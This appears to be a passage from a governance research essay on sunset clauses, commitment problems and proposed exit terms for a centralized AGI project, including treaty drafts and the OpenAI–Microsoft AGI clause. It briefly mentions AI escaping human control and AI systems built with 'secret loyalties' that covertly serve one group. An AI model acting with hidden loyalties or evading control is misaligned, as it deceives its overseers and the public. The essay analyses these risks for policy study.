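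Surveillance continued after the law expired. A special court approves the rules for collection each year, and Congress had provided that an approval already in force would outlast the statute. The court gave its latest approval in March, so agencies can collect until March 17, 2027. In *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, Shutt quotes an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who expected "no immediate consequences". Senator Chuck Grassley was less sure and warned that lawsuits might interrupt the surveillance. In November Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that collection had not fallen substantially, but he still wanted the law renewed because companies might begin refusing to cooperate.

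The lapse did weaken the government's bargaining position. The Attorney General and the heads of the intelligence community and the CIA asked Congress to act by December 9. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports pressure to add the renewal to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority can demand changes. Congress has passed that bill every year since 1961. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

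In this case, the power needed a positive vote to continue past its first deadline, and that deadline took effect against the wishes of the President, the intelligence agencies and the leaders of the House. But the agencies lost almost nothing for at least five months, because the power had a second expiry date nine months after the first. The effect of a sunset clause therefore depends partly on what happens to approvals that the holder obtained before the deadline.

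### Who has to act

These cases follow three designs, which differ in what happens when nobody can agree.

| Design | What keeps the power going | What ends it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature must renew | A new law | Failure to pass one | Most Texas agencies; Section 702 |
| Holder renews | A notice from the holder | The holder's silence, or a new law | National emergencies |
| Review only | Nothing | A new law | Texas river authorities |

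Section 702 ended because 218 members of one chamber voted no. Ending an emergency that the president wants to keep takes far more votes, because he can veto Congress's resolution and an override needs two thirds of both chambers. In 2019, Congress passed two resolutions to end Trump's emergency at the southern border. He vetoed both, and neither override succeeded. A president therefore needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators to keep an emergency that most of Congress opposes.

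Under the review-only design, a deadline produces only a report, so the design barely qualifies as a sunset clause. One bill in the Texas Legislature, for example, ordered a review of an investigative office but specified that the office would not end just because legislators failed to continue it.

The effect of a required vote still depends on whether the voters are independent of whoever holds the power. Egypt's parliament, which the ruling party dominated, kept renewing the state of emergency that began in 1981 and lasted until 2012. French legislators were more independent, but they still extended the emergency declared after the November 2015 Paris attacks six times. It ended on November 1, 2017, after they had written several of its powers into ordinary law.

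Cross-country research is more informative about how emergencies affect governments than about how often they end on time. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Governments tend to declare emergencies when they are already in trouble, so the emergency may not have caused all of the decline. The finding doesn't measure how many emergencies outlast their deadlines, and the American rate may not hold elsewhere.

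### Two biases in the counts

Renewals are easier to find than lapses because a president who continues an emergency publishes a notice, but nobody has to announce that one has run out. The Brennan Center says the swine flu emergency "does not appear to have ever been terminated or continued", and six newer entries on its list show neither a renewal nor an ending. Lapses of minor statutes would be even harder to count, since no institute lists every power that officials stopped using.

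The choice of what to count can exaggerate how rarely time limits take effect. Five of 91 emergencies have lapsed, or about 5%. But the 24 oldest surviving emergencies have together passed about 500 yearly deadlines, so the lapse rate per deadline is 1% or less. Both rates are correct, but citing only the second can make sunset clauses look useless.

The other bias makes compliance look more likely than it might be for the holder of a powerful technology. Almost none of the bodies in these counts could have resisted. The Texas Lottery Commission could not have kept selling tickets after September 2025, because other state officials controlled its money and legal authority. Intelligence agencies are more powerful, but they depend on Congress for their budgets and on private companies for the messages they collect. A centralized AGI project might have its own revenue and a technology the government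 could not do without.

The first bias makes time limits look weaker than they are, and the second makes them look stronger than they would be for an AGI project. There is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. The second seems more serious because better records could correct the first, but counting more Texas agencies would not show how a body with real power to resist would behave.

### Technologies counted at their invention

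A better sample would consist of technologies. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list that comes close, covering major innovations from the 1880s to 2023. It includes general-purpose technologies, ambitious goals that scientists had openly pursued, and important technologies with both civilian and military uses. An exploratory forecast used the list to estimate whether the US government would control the first AGI.

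The exercise defined control as the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying a technology. It classed about 7.7 of 27.5 innovations, or 28%, as under US government control. The counts are fractional because several parties shared control of some innovations. Government employees finished about six of the 7.7, and contractors finished the rest. The government-controlled share was 35% during wars and the Cold War and 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for projects that would cost more than a billion dollars at today's scale and 24% for cheaper ones.

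Critics of the exercise objected to some of the labels. It classed the airplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers worked independently, though the armed forces later directed much of the industry. It also classed the decoding of the human genome as free of government control, though the government had started the project and paid for most of it. The author replied that the labels were reasonable approximations and described the results as input for further research.

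The dispute over the airplane shows why the list can't yet answer how monopolies end. It records who was in control at roughly the moment of invention, which was all the forecast needed, and control can change greatly afterwards. Nobody seems to have taken the government-controlled cases and followed each one to its end. To do that, a researcher would have to:

- drop the cases where the government led development but others could build the same thing, since those were not monopolies
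- add monopolies that companies and other governments held
- record, year by year, who controlled each of the five layers
- keep the monopolies that have not ended in the sample, marked as unfinished, instead of leaving them out

Estimating how often holders of a technology give up control would take a lot of work and produce an imprecise answer. Control over atomic energy moved in stages over half a century, so one technology can require dozens of judgements, and secrecy would hide some of the most relevant cases. Even with perfect records, the US government accounts for only about eight technologies on the list. If holders had given up control in two of those eight, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 3% to 65%.

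## Why holders let go, and what AGI would change

Even without a count of how often holders give up control, theory can help explain why a holder would keep or break a promise to do so. Most of this theory comes from people who study wars and coups, where broken promises do more harm and have attracted more attention.

### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) tried to explain why countries sometimes go to war. Because war is costly, they should nearly always be able to divide what they are fighting over in a way that leaves both better off. One reason they fight is that each conceals how strong or determined it is. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good deal but cannot trust each other to keep it.

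Fearon's simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, they may be unable to keep the peace. People often keep bargains because they expect to deal with each other again, but here the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. A monopoly's promise has the same problem if breaking it would leave everyone else too weak to respond.

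Fearon's account of preventive war is closer to the problem of technology. A country that is growing stronger might want to prevent an attack now by promising its rival that it won't use its future strength to demand more. But once it is stronger it will have good reason to demand more, and the rival knows this. The deal can fail even if neither government is greedy or mistaken about the other. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this made Germany more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

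Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how quickly power has to shift before bargaining fails. The rising country can offer its rival everything it has today plus a share of the future. It can't credibly offer to accept less in the future than it could then get by fighting. If attacking now is worth more to the rival than the best credible offer, the rival attacks. For two patient countries, this happens when

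Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising country's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the deal fails once the chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

Gradual shifts in power are easier to bargain over. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two countries bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, they never fight. Bargaining can fail when giving up one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, shifts power suddenly. An AI model's weights could be a concession of this kind, since anyone who gets the file gets the whole model. Forethought proposes that a leader sell rivals the weights of its smaller models, which would divide the transfer into steps.

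### Who inside resists

When a holder gives up control, some of its members lose more than others. In 1850 the United States had 14,518 kilometres of railway and Britain had 9,797, but the Russian Empire had 501. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that the landed elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary opposed industry because it threatened their political power. British landowners also stood to lose income, but they expected to stay in power and did not resist. People who keep power can tax whatever replaces their old income, but people who lose it must rely on compensation that nobody can bind a future government to pay.

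Their model describes a ruling monopolist who must decide whether to block a rival's better technology. Blocking pays if

(q − s) × T + profit − s × tax > cost of blocking

Here q is the monopolist's chance of staying in power if it blocks the technology, and s is its chance if it doesn't. T is the income that comes with power, "profit" is what the monopoly earns, and "tax" is what the monopolist could collect from the rival's business. Suppose T is 50, profit is 10 and tax is 20. If the monopolist is sure to stay in power either way, blocking would leave it 10 worse off even before the cost of blocking, so it lets the rival in. If its chance of staying in power is 90% with blocking and 50% without, blocking is worth 20, and it will pay up to that much.

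Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation of the difference between these countries speculative, and a monopolist blocking a rival isn't quite the same as one handing over its own technology. But their model suggests that the leaders of an AGI project would share income more readily than control, much as the United States gave the world a better GPS signal but no say in running the system. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002) adds that outside threats can make elites less likely to block change. Russia's rulers dropped their opposition to industry after defeat in the Crimean War showed them the danger of falling behind.

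Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, found that groups reached better outcomes when their members had more ways to bind themselves, even if a good outcome required moving power from one player to another. Laboratory subjects play for small sums under rules the experimenter enforces, so the study doesn't show how governments behave.

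### A worked example

Suppose a monopoly is worth 10 a year to its holder while its lead lasts and 2 a year after rivals catch up. If the holder shares control instead, it gets 6 a year throughout, because its partners invest in the common system and don't build their own. The comparison covers 20 years and values a gain in the last year the same as one now.

Sharing brings 6 × 20 = 120. Keeping control with a lead of L years brings 10 × L + 2 × (20 − L), or 40 + 8L. The two are equal when L is 10.

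| Length of the lead | Total from keeping control | Total from sharing | Better for the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 72 | 120 | Share |
| 8 years | 104 | 120 | Share |
| 10 years | 120 | 120 | No difference |
| 15 years | 160 | 120 | Keep |
| All 20 years | 200 | 120 | Keep |

A holder whose lead will last less than 10 years would share out of self-interest and have no reason to change its mind later. If the lead turns out to be permanent, the holder earns 10 a year by breaking a promise to share, instead of 6 by keeping it. It will therefore keep a signed promise only if a breach costs it more than 4 a year, for example through lost trade or court penalties.

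With these payoffs, sharing is better for the holder only if the lead will last less than half the period the holder cares about. An official who thinks four years ahead would keep any lead that will last more than two years, even if sharing would be better for the country.

Holders also don't know how long their leads will last. Suppose a holder expects its lead to last five years but thinks it might be permanent. Keeping control is worth 80 if the lead lasts five years and 200 if it is permanent, so a one-in-three chance of a permanent lead is enough to make keeping control as good as sharing. A holder may therefore keep control even if it thinks its rivals will probably catch up.

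### Sorting the historical cases

| The holder's situation | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It expected its lead to shrink | The American majority in Intelsat | It kept its promise to renegotiate |
| The power was already worth little to it | The deliberate error in GPS; approval of changes to the internet's root zone; the wartime science office | It let go, sometimes years late |
| Somebody could punish a refusal | AT&T; the synthetic rubber plants; the Army's atomic program | It complied |
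| It expected a long lead, and nobody could compel it | The American atomic bomb in 1946 | It offered to share only on its own terms and schedule |

The last row shows how much a forecast can matter. Groves expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last about 20 years, and in the example a holder with that lead keeps control. The monopoly actually lasted four years, and a holder with that lead shares control. Even if Groves had forecast this correctly, Stalin might have refused any deal.

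A simple model is easy to fit to cases afterwards, and the numbers in the example are invented. Intelsat is the best test because records show that American officials expected their lead to shrink when they made the promise. In most of the other cases, we have to infer the holder's expectations from what it did. No case in the table involves a holder that expected its lead to grow, faced nobody able to compel it, and gave up control anyway. An AGI project could be in that position if its lead grew, so a lot depends on whether AI leads shrink or grow.

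### How long AI leads last now

At present, followers catch up quickly. According to *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best models with published weights were about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025. Between January and May 2026, the lag averaged four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many tests. That is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026.

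The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compared public tests with private ones that developers can't train on and found the gap almost twice as large on the private tests. If Epoch's index understates the gap by as much, open models are nearly eight months behind. The post also notes that companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which lowers their scores and makes the gap look larger than it is.

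Even an eight-month lag is far below the ten-year threshold in the example. But these lags come from a market in which followers can buy chips, hire the leader's researchers and study its products. A centralized AGI project would try to prevent much of this. Epoch's figures are better evidence about rivals the project could not control. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company that an American-led project could not simply order to stop.

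### Whether a lead could grow

The best-known reason to expect a growing lead is that AI systems might speed up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this feedback. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Better algorithms affect the next discoveries directly, usually by making them harder to find. They also produce more capable models, which help with the research. The authors measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another, and combine them:

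total feedback = direct effect + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on discovery)

If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even with no additional researchers or chips. If it is below 1, progress slows unless those inputs grow. For example, a direct effect of 0.4 plus the product of two other effects of 0.7 each gives a total of 0.89. If those two effects rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.04, so modest improvements in each step could push the loop over the threshold.

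The threshold also matters for leads. If two projects have the same staff and chips and learn nothing from each other, one that starts four months ahead stays four months ahead. Below the threshold, the follower's efficiency gets proportionally closer to the leader's over time, but above it the proportional gap widens, because each month brings a larger proportional gain than the last. If progress ran five times as fast as it does now, a four-month lag would mean a gap of about 40 points on Epoch's index instead of 8. A project with more chips than its rivals could also increase its lead in months.

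Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI development would reach self-sustaining acceleration if each additional point on Epoch's index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the figure at roughly 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration probably isn't happening, but that the feedback appears to be strengthening and might reach the threshold soon.

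This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, as the authors say, and the AI companies hold most of the data that would improve it. The biggest unknowns are how quickly efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending among people, data and computation, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. A company's own estimate of its speedup wouldn't settle the question, because the slowest step, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, can limit overall progress even when other work gets much faster.

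Shortages of human judgement, data or computation could weaken the feedback even after the feedback passes the threshold. AI could also become very good at improving AI without becoming much better at other valuable work. The leader would then extend its lead on research benchmarks but gain much less power over the rest of the world.

Outsiders might not notice a growing lead in time to respond. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number", modeled on the number used to measure whether an epidemic is spreading. When the number is above 1, improvements amplify each other from one generation of systems to the next. A developer can pass that point before its progress visibly accelerates, and it can also progress rapidly without passing it. Rivals who judge by published results could therefore react too late, or react to a false alarm.

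### Needing other people less

Holders have often kept promises because they needed something from the people they had promised. The government needed physicists in 1946, and Intelsat needed foreign ground stations. An AGI project might need outsiders much less. If AI systems did most of its research, scientists who threatened to leave would have little influence over it. If they also earned its revenue and helped defend it, the project would depend less on taxpayers and allies. In the example, the project would then lose less by breaking a promise, possibly less than 4 a year, and gain at least as much as before.

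Chip manufacturing is the strongest reason to think other countries could have leverage over an AGI project. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, and even a project run by the US government would need both for some time. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold essential parts of chip manufacturing unless the project gave them its model weights.

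But a chip embargo mainly prevents growth, because the project keeps the chips it already has. It would hurt much less if AI research could accelerate without more computation, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration. A project could also build its own factories. Suppose breaking the promise gains the holder 4 a year for twenty years, but an embargo takes away 5 a year for the first eight, until its own factories open. The holder would lose 1 a year for eight years and then gain 4 a year for twelve, a net gain of 40. The threat would deter only a holder that couldn't wait that long.

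Forethought argues that its preferred design, a coalition of governments, would be less likely than a single government to become an autocracy, because its members could oppose each other. But Forethought also acknowledges that the coalition could include every country in the chip supply chain, leaving no outsider able to check it by withholding an essential component.

Some people also hope that a large project would have so many veto points, where a person or body can refuse consent, that nobody could seize control of it. Vetoes would help if breaking the promise required an action, such as training a forbidden model. But if the holders could break it by doing nothing, anyone with a veto could block the handover. As with sunset clauses, the effect depends on what happens when the parties can't agree.

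### Copies that nobody can recall or count

Inspectors can count and guard bombs and reactors, but an AI model's weights are a file. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that governments have found it much harder to control knowledge and software than physical objects. When nuclear secrets leaked, the loss was irreversible, and other countries could reach the same results with enough research. Because export controls on encryption failed, he warns against policies that depend heavily on controlling the distribution of weights. He also thinks a lasting monopoly on the most advanced AI may be as unrealistic as the nuclear monopoly American officials hoped to keep after 1945.

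Published model weights can't be recalled, so publishing them is an unusually credible way to give up know-how. Fearon points out that a rising country can gain by giving away some sources of its strength, because this makes its promises believable and may save it from attack. A project that released its model's weights would be doing something similar, although it could keep its chips and train a better model.

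The safety argument for a monopoly is also an argument against releasing the weights. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A much more capable model would be more dangerous in the wrong hands, and a project that released one by mistake could not take back the weights. A cautious project may therefore be least willing to give up control in the most credible way, by releasing the weights.

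A promise to delete weights is safe but hard to verify. Watching someone erase a disk gives little assurance, because another copy could be anywhere. Inspectors would do better to monitor the large data centres needed to run a powerful model for many users, which are the kind of physical asset Vermeer thinks governments can control. Monitoring them wouldn't reveal a hidden copy, but it could make one much less useful to its owner.

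### Whose choice it would be

Forethought claims that handing back power would be the winning project's own choice. Its argument starts with the instructions that developers give an AGI about how to behave. Someone must settle unclear cases and decide when to change the instructions, and by default that would be the project's governing board. If the AGI then quickly produced far more capable systems, the board would control those as well. In a scenario it calls speculative, Forethought suggests that such a project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing similar systems.

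If a project did become that powerful, the claim would be true almost by definition. In the example, the project would have a permanent lead and nobody could impose a cost of 4 a year, so only its leaders' own values would make them keep the promise. The American bomb monopoly is the nearest case and is at least consistent with the claim, although the United States of 1946 was far weaker than the project Forethought imagines.

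The claim is weaker as a prediction because it requires a much larger and longer-lasting lead than any AI developer has now. Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to produce such a lead without additional inputs, and there is little evidence about what would happen if it became strong enough.

Other countries could also act before the project became dominant. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, another LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to this period and finds a significant risk that rivals would attack before one state built superintelligence. Forethought expects that excluded countries might steal weights, cut corners on safety or launch strikes, and it recommends that the project offer them large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. Powell's result explains why such assurances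 would be hard to make credible. The faster the project's power grows, the less its rivals can trust promises about its future behaviour, and the more reason they have to act at once.

Whether a company or a government runs the project would also affect who could force it to give up control. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its government could monitor it and take it over. A company's promise to give up control would therefore be easier to enforce than a government's, as AT&T's case suggests. Forethought still prefers a project led by governments, because it expects the state to take over a successful company anyway and doubts that corporate boards could restrain a chief executive with that much power.

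### What would stop one project from ignoring its checks

In a 2024 note, Forethought argues against having one Western project, mainly by asking what would concretely stop it from ignoring the checks and balances on it once it had huge amounts of power. Competing projects have the expertise to notice each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it, and they have to sell good services to survive. A single project might also sell access and accept audits, but only because a policy required it to, and those in charge could change the policy. With fewer independent experts watching, it would also be easier for someone to build in "secret loyalties", so that the AI systems covertly served one person or group. A single project would probably also work more closely with the White House than several could, since there is only one president.

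The historical cases suggest that checks on a monopoly work when someone with independent power enforces them, as a court did against AT&T. Courts, legislatures, suppliers and staff could restrain an AGI project while it still needed their cooperation. If it came to need them less, they would lose influence just as the project became more tempted to ignore them. Some of them might act before that happened.

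Forethought's question is harder for a single project, but having several doesn't fully avoid it. To prevent one of them from pulling far ahead, Forethought would have regulators supervise its training, make it sell cheap access to models close to its best, and require it to sell the weights of its smaller ones. A regulator would have to enforce these rules against the strongest company in the country, which might have the military's support, as AT&T did. With several projects, though, the regulator would have allies, since every competitor would want the rules enforced. Forethought thinks well-implemented rules could make the risk of total dominance very low, though it accepts that the leader would still be hugely powerful.

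Forethought's conclusion is also less firm than the question implies. It says the conclusion could be wrong if, for example, someone designs a robust way for a single project to sell advanced AI services and manage the risk of a coup. Forethought had seen no very convincing design when it wrote the note.

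## Exit and sunset terms written for AGI so far

No government has signed terms for ending a centralized AGI project, but researchers have drafted some, and two AI companies made promises that depended on how capable their systems became. Most of these texts lack something that past handovers needed to succeed, such as a date, a named successor or someone able to punish a breach. Both promises changed in 2026, before either had taken effect.

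### An interim treaty modelled on Intelsat

The most detailed draft is a plain-English treaty by the philosopher William MacAskill, which Forethought published in January 2026 as an appendix to his note on an international project. MacAskill calls the note closer to work in progress than a normal publication and doesn't currently plan to take the research further. His treaty would create an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI" on interim terms. Its members would have to make "definitive arrangements" no later than 2045 or five years after AGI is developed, whichever comes first.

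The members would have until 2035 if AGI arrived in 2030, and until 2045 if it arrived in 2043 or if they never agreed that it had arrived. Without the fixed 2045 deadline, a country that liked the interim terms could prolong them by disputing whether the project had built AGI.

MacAskill's definition makes such a dispute likely. It counts a system as AGI only if the system can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He acknowledges that this is a much higher bar than some people use. A system that could plan military campaigns and do most AI research might not qualify because nurses and electricians still did their jobs more cheaply. The five years could therefore begin after the project had gained most of its power, when the commitment problem would be at its worst.

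An expert committee would decide "if necessary" whether the project had reached AGI, but MacAskill doesn't say who would appoint the committee. The appointment is not on his list of decisions that need a two-thirds majority, so a simple majority would apparently be enough. The United States would have one by itself.

MacAskill also leaves the content of the definitive arrangements open. The 1964 Intelsat agreement at least set some principles for its successor, such as giving every party a chance to contribute to general policy. MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions early, which is reasonable when nobody knows what AGI will be like. But the members would reach the deadline with no agreed minimum terms and no rule about what happens if they miss it. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did for three years past their target, the United States would keep its majority.

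### Who could rewrite the treaty

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity. The eight other founding members would share 15%, and countries in good standing would share 10%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would follow equity, except that companies and individuals would get none.

Nine kinds of decision need two thirds of the votes, including releasing a model's weights, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. If countries bought all the shares on sale, the United States would have 52 votes and need about 14.7 more to pass one of these decisions. The other eight founders would have 15, so the nine founders could pass any decision without other countries' votes.

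MacAskill also wants companies to invest, partly to make the plan more acceptable to the private sector. But nobody votes the shares that a company buys, so each purchase raises the American share of the votes that remain. If companies bought the whole 23%, the American share would be

52 / (52 + 15 + 10) = 52 / 77 = 67.5%

This is just above two thirds, so the United States could amend the treaty, including its 2045 deadline, on its own. It might also start out with this power, because the shares go on sale in stages. Until other countries buy some, the total is the same 77 votes, assuming unsold shares carry none.

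The result could be even more lopsided, because it isn't clear that the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes. MacAskill lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members get. If non-members' shares carry no vote and all 10% went to non-members, the total would drop to 67.

| Shares bought by other countries | US share of votes if good-standing shares vote | US share if they don't |
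|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| 5 of the 23 points | 63.4% | 72.2% |
| 12 of the 23 points | 58.4% | 65.8% |
| All 23 points | 52.0% | 57.8% |

To bring the American share below two thirds, other countries would have to buy slightly more than one percentage point if the good-standing shares vote, and more than eleven, about half of everything on sale, if they don't.

The main text of MacAskill's note includes a second test that would prevent this. A major decision would also need the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding members, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight. The treaty text in the appendix omits this test, probably by oversight, since MacAskill wants "meaningful constraints on US power" over the most important decisions. Governments that signed the appendix as written would not have that protection. Intelsat avoided the same problem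 by requiring a fixed margin above the largest member's votes.

Small countries would have little say. The board of governors would seat only countries with more than 1% of the investment. The shares set aside for countries in good standing would give even India, with about a sixth of the world's people, only about 0.9% of the equity if every country qualified.

The United States could also block any major decision, since the other members could never have more than 48% of the votes. Enforcement is a major decision, so they could not vote to penalise the United States for ignoring the 2045 deadline. They would have to rely on the kill switches and the encrypted weights.

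MacAskill designed those safeguards against an American seizure of the data centres, but they would also give the partners some leverage over a missed deadline. The partners could refuse to decrypt the next model or threaten to shut the data centres down. They would lose the same services and profits in a shutdown, so the threat is more believable in response to a seizure than to a year's delay. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". Once the partners had agreed to decrypt a model, the United States might be able to copy it from the half of the computing power on its soil.

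### A US project with a board and no end date

Hastings-Woodhouse instead assumes that the US government has already centralized AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. She proposes seven "safety features" to make such a project less dangerous, but an end date isn't among them.

She does want its leaders to plan for the "end-state" from the beginning. They should work out how the United States could use the advantage AGI would give it without violence, while respecting adversaries' sovereignty and avoiding retaliation. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and says that if it proves impossible, the project should be willing to put diplomacy first. This advice doesn't call for giving other countries any control over the technology.

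Her rules for pausing are more specific. The project would define levels of risk at which development must halt, and either technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, developers would have to make a positive case that the next stage is safe before starting it. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could stop the project from training a new model or giving its systems wider permissions.

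The checkpoints resemble a sunset clause with a renewal vote, because work stops unless somebody approves more of it. But a pause would leave the monopoly in place, since nobody else could build AGI in the meantime. The board could stop the project but would have no power to make it share.

Two other features of her proposal could make a later handover easier. A separate program would develop ways to verify international limits on AI, possibly with controls built into the chips. A geopolitics division would prepare responses to crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

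### An agreement to halt until superintelligence is safe

Some researchers would rather stop all developers than choose one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that advanced AI escapes human control. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

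The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The coalition would also track AI chips and restrict research that makes training more efficient. MacAskill's treaty would require approval only above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the first treaty's limit.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it:

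- alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, have a record over several years of solving the problems they meet
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored AI development project exists and proceeds with due caution

The paper leaves the exact details open. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, for instance. Under the last condition on the list, the halt could end with the creation of something close to a centralized AGI project, and none of the conditions covers how that project would end.

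The treaty itself has no end date. All parties would review it every three years, but only its Executive Council could amend it, and only by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could keep the halt in force by blocking amendments. Scher and colleagues think a short pause, of five years for example, might not be enough, and they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders could later shorten.

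A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The draft's conditions for withdrawal go further than those its authors say they have found in earlier treaties. They also mention stronger options they left out of the draft, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters.

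A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But a surprise inspection also needs the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each apparently block inspections of their own sites. In practice, each would depend on its own intelligence agencies and on its right to take Protective Actions without waiting for the council.

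The paper acknowledges that political support doesn't yet exist and that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the treaty. The treaty makes an early exit hard and a later exit easy to block, which fits the paper's view that lifting the halt too soon could kill everyone. Someone who thinks that danger is small would see its terms as a permanent ban that two governments control.

### Plans that avoid a single developer

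The philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model would let private companies build AGI and sell shares to investors everywhere, including foreign governments. It needs no exit date because foreigners could gain ownership gradually, while the companies were still growing. The host government would regulate and tax the companies, so a major step would need the consent of both the company and the government.

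Buying shares gives outsiders a claim on profits and possibly some votes, but not the model's weights or any authority over the host government. A foreign government with a fifth of the shares could lose its influence if the host country nationalized the company or restricted foreign owners. Founders who sold only a minority of the voting shares would keep control. Selling shares could therefore spread wealth widely while barely changing who operates the AI and makes the rules.

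*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes a negotiated slowdown in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit had earlier published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about a race to superintelligence. It presents the new scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

According to Axios' *First look*, *AI 2040* calls for the two countries to agree on a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries develop AI gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, said the companies should be open about everything except the model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, writes that the plan is meant to prevent two outcomes, the loss of human control and a temporary monopoly over superintelligence.

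Under this plan, the leaders would share know-how before superintelligence exists, while they still have reasons to bargain, instead of promising to share it later. They could not take back what they had published. According to Buteau, other companies and countries would nearly catch up to the frontier, and no state could safely break the deal by suddenly using a large computing cluster to try to build superintelligence. This assumes that dangerous progress will keep requiring large data centres and scarce chips.

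In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040. That date doesn't work as a sunset clause, because nobody's powers would end then. The two governments would also have to maintain the slowdown for about a decade. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario left out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies, which the reader thought it had strong political motives to do. If that happened during the slowdown, the United States would have a centralized project without any exit terms.

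Another proposal, *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, calls for an international organisation to control computing resources, with decision-making "initially" based on the European Coal and Steel Community. That body supervised its members' coal and steel industries from 1952 until July 2002, when its founding treaty reached its fifty-year limit. This is a rare case of an international body for a strategic industry ending on its appointed date, but it counts as a change of holder. The European Community, which the same member states had built over those fifty years, took over the older body's assets and work.

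### Two company promises that changed in 2026

For years, Microsoft's licence under its partnership with OpenAI covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended the licence through 2032 and to models built after AGI, but OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue only until the panel confirmed AGI.

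On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed, in a statement that Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison (2026)). On April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

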